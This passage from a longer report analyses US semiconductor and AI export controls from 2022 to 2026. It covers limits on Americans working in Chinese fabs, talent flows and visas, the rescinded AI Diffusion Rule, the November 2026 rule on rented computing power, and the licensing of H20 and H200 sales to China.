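| Repairs a machine in that fab as an employee of a Dutch toolmaker | No, since October 2023 |
| Services equipment that only packages finished chips | Generally no |
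| Publishes research on etching while working at a university in Shanghai | No |

The rule restricts only some work for Chinese chip companies. An American who designs chipmaking tools in Shanghai but never approves, delivers or services one is probably not covered, though taking controlled American know-how there would require a separate license. The exemption for employees of American and allied companies covers only the individuals, so an American toolmaker, which is itself a US person, is still bound by the rule.

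### What companies and their staff did

Companies reacted to the October 2022 rule before BIS had explained much of it. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that within a week the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun withdrawing staff from the memory maker YMTC or were preparing to. The new limit on Americans may not have been the only cause, because BIS had also put YMTC on its list of companies it could not verify.

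Chip-equipment makers had dozens of employees working inside YMTC's factory, as Asia Economy's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support* reports. The companies stopped supporting machines already in use and paused installing new ones. ASML told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers, according to TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022).

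The rule also put pressure on Americans who worked directly for Chinese companies. Gordon (2022) wrote in *Fortune* that the rule could force hundreds of Chinese-American executives to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. Press reports said that YMTC and the Chinese toolmaker Naura had stood down American workers.

AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching tools, was especially exposed to the controls on people. Its founder, Gerald Yin, had worked for Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials in Silicon Valley and become a US citizen. According to Zhang's *Tech war*, the company announced that business was normal, but two American directors soon left its board, citing personal reasons. Two other American executives gave up their designation as core technical staff but remained employees, according to Shen.

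Yin gave up his American citizenship. AMEC's annual report listed him as a US citizen for 2022 and as Chinese for 2024, according to Yicai Global. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that he planned to sell some of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change. AMEC has not given his reason, though many in the industry suspect it was the American rule. If they are right, the United States lost a citizen because of the rule, and China kept the benefit of his experience. AMEC's revenue grew 44 percent in the first half of 2025.

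### Engineers from ASML

BIS cannot restrict foreigners working abroad the way it restricts US persons. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* connects this limit with Washington's reliance on allied governments. For example, the Netherlands had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, but Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML could still go to China and work on a prototype EUV machine there.

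Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers worked under false names. China began recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, who once headed ASML's light source technology, went to a Shanghai institute where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that copying ASML's EUV machine would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers.

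The laboratory needed parts as well as experience. It salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, but it still lacked mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips. This account comes from anonymous sources, though patent filings and recruitment documents support parts of it.

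European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. Given these limits, a China specialist quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) may have been too harsh in suggesting that the Dutch authorities were guilty of a "massive security failure". The Dutch government is preparing to require research institutions to screen staff who work with sensitive technology.

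### Visas

Visa rules also affect who can study and work in the United States, but they are immigration law. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use them to control a person's entry and employment, while BIS licenses the release of particular technology.

On May 29, 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had links to organizations that supported China's military-civil fusion policy. The links included past study, employment or funding. Undergraduates were exempt. The government did not publish a list of the organizations, so applicants could not be sure whether their old university counted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the measure could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. President Biden kept it in force.

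A student refused entry to the United States loses access even to open university courses and fundamental research, which the EAR do not control. She can still read the published research in China, so the measure makes most sense as a way to deny her practical laboratory experience.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump said Chinese students were welcome, as part of a trade understanding with Beijing. That September he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for many H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners. From February 2026 the lottery for these visas favored applicants with higher wages. Neither H-1B change singled out China, but Chinese citizens are the second-largest group of H-1B workers after Indians.

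### Where researchers choose to work

MacroPolo, then the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those it ranked in the top fifth, the share working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. The share who had earned their first degree in China also rose, from 29 to 47 percent, so the share working there could have grown without anyone leaving the United States.

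The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass departure of established researchers, but the study did not count younger researchers who never came. A Stanford study of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

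Comparable counts of chip engineers are scarcer. CSET found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017, before most of the recent restrictions. A 2023 study by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent, in all fields, rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Many of the scientists surveyed feared investigation by the American government.

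Critics argue that restrictions push talented people toward China. They often cite Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist whom the American government accused of communist sympathies in 1950 and allowed to leave for China in 1955, where he became a founder of the Chinese missile program. The 2007 advisory committee applied the argument to ordinary companies, saying that if an American firm cannot give its best candidate the information she needs, the firm loses her work and she may take her skills elsewhere.

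Defenders reply that China attracts experts with money, laboratories and prestige, whatever Washington does. The ASML engineers' departure from the Netherlands supports this, since American deemed export rules did not cause it. China's recruiting drive also began three years before BIS restricted Americans in Chinese fabs, though Huawei was already on the Entity List when it began, and China had a stronger reason to pay for expertise.

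The two sides are partly discussing different measures. A ban on servicing machines in a Chinese fab removes help that the fab needs immediately, and few of the people affected were likely to bring new skills to the United States. General suspicion of Chinese-born scientists affects people who already work in the United States and mostly want to stay. Xie and colleagues measured the effects of a criminal enforcement campaign and the atmosphere around it, so their results are weak evidence against narrow licensing rules.

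### China's limits on its own experts

China also restricts travel by its AI experts. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. According to other press reports, some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale.

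In October 2025 China announced a rule much like the American limit on US persons. Chinese citizens would need permission to help foreign companies mine or process rare earths or make magnets from them. China suspended the rule in November after the trade agreement with Washington.

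## Countries, AI models and rented computing power, 2025 and 2026

Computing power can cross a border as easily as know-how, without anyone traveling. Since late 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a license to obtain an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world, but it could still rent time on chips owned by others. A company in Shanghai could, for example, sign a contract with a data center in Malaysia, send its data and programs there over the internet, and start training a language model from its own office. Servers in Malaysia would run the training for several weeks. The company would then download the finished model, a large file of numbers, without any chip leaving Malaysia.

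BIS had long held that a company renting out remote access to computing power exports nothing by doing so. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, years before the limits on AI chips. After those limits took effect, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but Chinese companies that could lawfully rent computing power had little reason to pay smugglers.

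The Biden administration tried to limit how much computing power most countries could have. The Trump administration dropped that plan and, a year and a half later, limited who could rent computing power.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to varying degrees for different groups of countries. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the groups.

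| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, such as Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Unlimited, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country |
| Embargoed countries | China, more than 20 others under a US arms embargo, and Macau | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Everyone else | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Brazil and Malaysia | License or license exception, within a cap for each country |

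The cap for each country in the last group was 790 million TPP. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could have the cap raised, at most to double. Small orders had a separate allowance. Under the exception for low processing performance, a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so these limits translate into chips:

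| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One country | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| One country with security commitments | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |

The caps would barely have affected a hospital in Lisbon that wanted one server with eight chips, although Portugal was outside the allied group. Eight H100s total about 127,000 TPP, less than half a percent of the yearly allowance. The caps mattered to the few countries outside the allied group that were planning very large data centers, mainly in the Gulf and Asia.

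Companies that built such centers could apply for one of two approvals. A universal approval let a company from the United States or an allied country build without further licenses anywhere except in embargoed countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. A national approval was open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo, but it covered only named locations and a set amount of computing power. Both required companies to meet security conditions and report to BIS.

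### A control on the model itself

The rule also created the first export control on the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published the weights or the model was weaker than the best model with published weights.

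An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 of them would need nearly five months to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Few companies could afford this in early 2025. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, which would come to only about a tenth of the limit even if every chip had run at top speed throughout.

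Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a license to send controlled weights to any country, with a presumption of approval for the 18 allies and of denial for everyone else. Under an accompanying new version of the foreign direct product rule, weights made abroad were subject to the EAR if the data center that made them, or a major component of it, consisted of controlled chips subject to the EAR.

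This would have restricted renting indirectly. If the Shanghai company had trained a large enough model in Malaysia, American rules would have covered the finished weights, and the company would have needed a license to send them to Shanghai, which officials would normally have refused. It could still have lawfully trained a smaller model and sent it home.

### Objections and withdrawal

Foreign governments objected to how the rule grouped countries. It classed ten of the 27 members of the European Union as close allies but not the other 17, among them Poland, Austria and Portugal. The European Commission complained that this divided the EU's single market. The caps also applied to Israel, India and Switzerland.

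American companies argued that the rule would lose them customers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that countries with a cap could not be sure of getting the chips they needed and would look to China. Uncertain supply was a reasonable worry for any government planning a national AI program. A shift to China was less likely in the short run, because BIS estimated that Huawei was still making too few AI chips to meet demand even in China.

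Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists what BIS published in its place. In one statement, BIS called it a warning sign if a data center receiving chips trained AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such models could end up on the Entity List. BIS also warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating the EAR.

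A warning sign obliges a seller to investigate. It does not forbid the sale, and renting continued.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations although it was not enforced. For 18 months companies had to work out which parts still applied, since some only restated older guidance. Morrison Foerster therefore considers the formal repeal in November 2026 a major development. BIS removed the country groups, the control on model weights, the exception for low processing performance and the special approvals for data centers. It kept the exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so an advanced chip made in Taiwan on American-derived equipment is still subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

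### The order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic, an American AI company, an is-informed letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement applied equally to people from allied and hostile countries, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The government eased the requirement on June 26 and lifted it on June 30.

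The EAR let BIS require a license through such a letter when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for certain purposes, such as weapons programs or military intelligence. The Export Control Reform Act allows these controls only for national security and foreign policy. A letter needs no public notice and immediately binds the company that receives it.

It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Wiley Rein, BIS had held in several advisory opinions that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server, as long as the user cannot download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. The deemed export rule also excludes compiled programs. Even the control on weights that BIS had declined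 to enforce applied to copies of a model, not to its use.

In the government's favor, a capable model could reveal controlled technology to a user in its answers, and that would be an export under the old rules too. This is a better argument for requiring a license for particular users or subjects than for every foreigner.

Nationality was also a crude test of danger, since a Canadian doctor needed a license and an American criminal did not. But a government that suspects a serious risk and does not yet know who might exploit it has few quick options. A letter takes effect within a day, while a rule takes months to write. Sorting users by citizenship was probably impractical for Anthropic, since companies that sell access online seldom know it. This may be why Americans lost access too.

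The order lasted 18 days. Neither lifting it nor the November rule settled whether BIS can license the use of a model. The November rule deleted the only entry on the control list written for AI models, so an is-informed letter remains the most likely way for the government to restrict a model at short notice.

### Megaspeed

Lawyers had expected a rule on renting computing power for some time when a scandal involving Nvidia drew wide attention to the subject. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts the deals at $12 billion and cites reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. American officials were investigating Megaspeed for export violations.

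US intelligence reportedly suspected the businesswoman behind Megaspeed of spying for China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegation unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

BIS released its 132-page rule on rented computing power days after the resignation. A rule that long takes far more than a few days to write, so the affair cannot have produced it, though it may have settled an argument about when to issue the rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said China had exploited the loophole for years.

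### More than 12 million TPP

Since November 19, 2026, anyone sending advanced AI chips or servers to a data center anywhere has needed a license if they know the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s; the exact figure is 758. Officials review applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies trying to buy the same chips.

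A data center at the 12 million threshold, with about 758 H100s, could have completed DeepSeek's training run for V3 in about five months, if the work ran as efficiently on those chips. The control on model weights would have started much higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The same data center, with its chips at 40 percent of peak, would need more than ten years to perform that many.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception, which was more than twice as high. The comparison is loose, because the exception limited how many chips one buyer could receive in a year, while the new threshold limits how much computing power customers from embargoed countries can use at a time. But the firm is probably right that more companies will reach the new threshold.

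BIS adds up the computing power that all such customers can use at a site. If a data center in Thailand rents 300 H100s to a company from Beijing, 300 to one from Shenzhen and 200 to one from Macau, it provides 12.7 million TPP and is over the threshold, although each customer is far below it. BIS also counts data centers together if their networks let them share work as if they were one. An operator that splits 1,000 chips equally between two linked buildings is therefore still over the threshold. If the buildings are not linked, each provides 7.9 million TPP and needs no license. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

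The debate focuses on China, but the D:5 group also includes Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Nicaragua, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS reads "to or for" a company broadly, so the rule also covers a data center customer from an unrestricted country that uses rented chips to train models for a Chinese firm or to provide models to one. The chip seller therefore has to learn about the data center's customers, and sometimes about those customers' own customers. Holland & Knight and Katten read the rule to mean that if a data center refuses to provide this information, the seller counts as knowing of a forbidden use. The National Law Review describes the refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Under either reading, a seller without the information cannot safely ship.

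The duty also applies to whoever holds the chips. A data center that starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs its own license, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for centers that American companies run. Sellers must warn buyers about the license requirement when they ship the chips.

### The exception for recommendations

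A data center needs no license for computing power that customers use only for what BIS calls commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos or other content based on users' past behavior. Chinese online retailers and social media companies run very large ones, and some of their customers live in Southeast Asia. BIS judged that these systems do not pose the same threat as training advanced models. The seller must file a report to use the exception.

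The exception covers systems designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, not those that also generate new content. A shopping site may rent chips for a system that decides which shoes to show a customer, but the exception doesn't apply if the same system also writes the shoes' descriptions.

The same chip can serve both uses, so no specification can separate them. BIS therefore depends on what the data center and its customer report, much as it depended on sellers to recognize military buyers in the 1990s. Remote use makes checking even harder, because an inspector who visits the data center can count the chips but learns little about the work they are doing for someone in another country.

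### Was renting already illegal?

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these centers would be breaking.

The gap probably results from how the law works. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control in-country transfers, which include a change in how an item is used within one foreign country. If a center switches from serving Thai banks to serving Chinese AI companies, the use of its chips has changed, so BIS has a reasonable claim to require a license. If a center has served Chinese companies since it opened, the use has not changed, and it is less clear that continuing the service breaks any rule. BIS can still refuse to let that center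 have more chips, which is a strong threat because the center has to replace them every few years.

BIS also maintains that some of this renting was unlawful all along. The October 2023 rule required a license for chips sold "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this always included chips for a data center whose exclusive or main remote user is a Chinese company, meaning one with more than half of the computing power. It told companies in violation to report themselves. Take a Malaysian center with 4,000 H100s and a single Chinese customer:

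| H100s the customer rents | Share of the center | TPP | License under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | License under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5% | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 1,500 | 37.5% | 23.7 million | No | Yes |
| 2,500 | 62.5% | 39.6 million | Yes | Yes |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable, and the *Toaster* article in the National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed unnoticed since 2023. The words "for an entity" can be read the way BIS reads them. But BIS told a commenter in 2023 that it was still considering how to handle renting, which would be odd if its new rule had just covered the main cases. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

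Nvidia had meanwhile adopted a similar policy. According to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, which relays a CNBC report, the company indicated it would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The Malaysian center in the middle row would have met Nvidia's condition but now needs a license.

The rule has a stronger legal basis when applied to future transactions. BIS has licensed chips by their intended use since 2022, when it restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, and a chip sold to a data center in Bangkok is a physical item subject to the EAR. Regulating the service that the data center then sells goes further, and a court may have to decide whether the 2018 act allows it, unless Congress settles the matter first.

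### Five countries added and one moved up

The rule's other main change requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the buyer or use. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports listing the product, quantity, TPP and parties to the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while its Malaysian competitors have to apply for every shipment. BIS reviews these applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls.

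The Commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security advisor. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

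The United States eased its chip controls on the United Arab Emirates in 2026. Exports of advanced chips there had required licenses since 2023 because the country was in a group that raises missile concerns. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), BIS moved it on July 10, 2026 to Country Group A:5, a group of close partners, citing its defense partnership with the United States and its promises to protect American technology. This change alone would have ended the license requirement for every buyer in the country, so BIS kept a requirement for the Emirates and exempted only the government and approved organizations.

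The list of approved organizations is short. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* names two commercial Emirati entities, the AI company G42 and its infrastructure business Core42. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* adds the investment company MGX and several American companies with subsidiaries there, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The November rule kept these terms, and its control on data centers also applies in the Emirates. G42 can buy chips without a license but needs one to use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

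In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule put the Emirates, Malaysia and Brazil in the same group, with the same cap. Each country's access now depends on its own dealings with Washington, which suits governments that can offer investment or a military partnership. The rules are also harder to predict than a published cap, and predictability was one of the few advantages the Diffusion Rule offered to countries that disliked it.

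### Remote access in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power to regulate the use of chips over a network much as it regulates shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill would remove most of the doubt about the November rule. According to Mint, Nvidia warned customers in the preceding months that the bill could expose them to legal action if Chinese companies used their chips.

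A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, dates from June 26, 2026. Its sponsors, Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, want to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The proposal would rely on providers to notice misuse and choose to report their own paying customers.

The AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, has better prospects. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to such chips through overseas data centers. In early December 2026, Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense act, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act. Congress had not yet passed the defense act, but it has passed one every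 year for half a century.

### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by requiring a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the bill's options as facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server can show that it is within a certain distance, because data in an optical fiber travels at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 800 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about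 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could not reply to a Singaporean server in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because busy networks add delays. The method is also too coarse to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill and called its mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could implement them, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. Both accounts could be accurate, since a feature that Nvidia's engineers can build may still be untested across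 the industry.

The Chip Security Act may not require the signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require some kind of security mechanism and lets it choose periodic inspections instead of the signals. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that an owner who expects the inspectors can hide smuggled chips or bring missing ones back, and that surprise visits would work better. The objection is sound, and inspections in China in the 1990s had the same weakness because every visit needed the government's permission.

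Location checks would not help against renting, because chips in the Malaysian data center would report their location correctly while working for a customer in Shanghai. BIS has started to make buyers responsible for controlling remote access too. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China required Chinese buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

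## Sales resumed and rules suspended, 2025 and 2026

A January 2026 rule made it much easier for Chinese buyers to get American AI chips, though it also required them to screen their remote users. It was the clearest loosening of the chip controls since BIS introduced them in 2022. Over the previous year, the Trump administration had stopped sales of a weaker Nvidia chip and then allowed them again. It had also suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies as part of a trade deal with China.

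### The H20

Nvidia (2025) reported that the US government told it on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to send China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay below the 2023 limits. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

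Three months later the administration quietly reversed its decision, and officials assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). Fortune (2025) links the reversal to a truce in the trade war. Wccftech reports that John Moolenaar, the House China committee chair, objected that the H20 had helped companies such as DeepSeek to rise.

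In August 2025 the government began to grant licenses. HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee* reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. It also weakened the security argument for blocking H20 sales in April, since a payment to the Treasury did not make the chip safer to sell.

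The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors, state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia halted production of the chip in late August (Business Standard, *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*, 2026). It earned only about $60 million under the new licenses, so the US government's 15 percent share would have come to about $9 million.

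### The rule of January 15, 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's. It has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

BIS put the decision into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial for buyers in China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table uses the makers' specifications.

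| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The ceiling is just above AMD's chip, much as the 2022 limit was just below Nvidia's A100. Nvidia also asked to sell its Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not approve the request, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

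To qualify for the milder review, the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the seller has to certify that:

1. The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the seller's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a better generation for American users.
2. China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have, counting from its first commercial shipment in the United States.
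3. No military or weapons-related user, and no organization on the Entity List, will receive the chips or use them remotely.
4. The buyer screens its own customers and protects the site. If it rents out computing power, the seller must name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
5. An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

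BIS measures the volume cap in total processing performance (TPP), which for a single product is the same as counting chips. If American customers have bought a million H200s since the chip's launch, Chinese customers can buy up to half a million. A company cannot use this route for a chip designed only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, because the cap is half of American sales, which would be zero.

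Under the fourth condition, a buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. BIS was by then declining to enforce its general control on model weights, but it kept a narrower version for these sales.

The milder review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and shipments from there straight to China still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia must therefore bring the chips to the United States first, where a laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. The tariff avoids the legal difficulty of the H20 deal because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), Chinese officials fear hidden vulnerabilities in chips that pass through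 American territory.

Chinese-owned companies outside China still face the old policy. If Alibaba applies for H200s for a data center in Hangzhou, officials will judge the application on its merits, but they will normally refuse the same chips to its subsidiary in Singapore. The difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because American officials can check a site in Singapore more easily than one in Hangzhou.

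The rule made approval of a license application more likely, but every chip that needed a license on January 14 still needed one on January 15. The threshold increases of 1999 to 2002, by contrast, freed many computers from licensing altogether. Officials can become stricter again without amending the rule.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

The law normally keeps license applications confidential, but the chairs of certain congressional committees can obtain and publish them. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared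 for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same months | 879,868 |
| Held in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 H200s |
| Delivered to large mainland companies by November 2026 | about 10,000 H200s each to several companies |

The approvals cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications, according to Outlook India's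 *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But the January rule excludes military users as BIS defines them, and the Pentagon's list does not by itself restrict exports. The approvals may therefore have followed the rule, which would make the rule itself the source of the problem McGuire sees.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up license approvals. Nvidia's top lawyer told lawmakers on December 2, 2026 that the Commerce Department had shown the company its proposed sale conditions early that year. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their position, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Agencies often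 consult the companies they regulate, but less often the buyers a control is meant to restrain. It is unclear whether officials accepted any of the edits.

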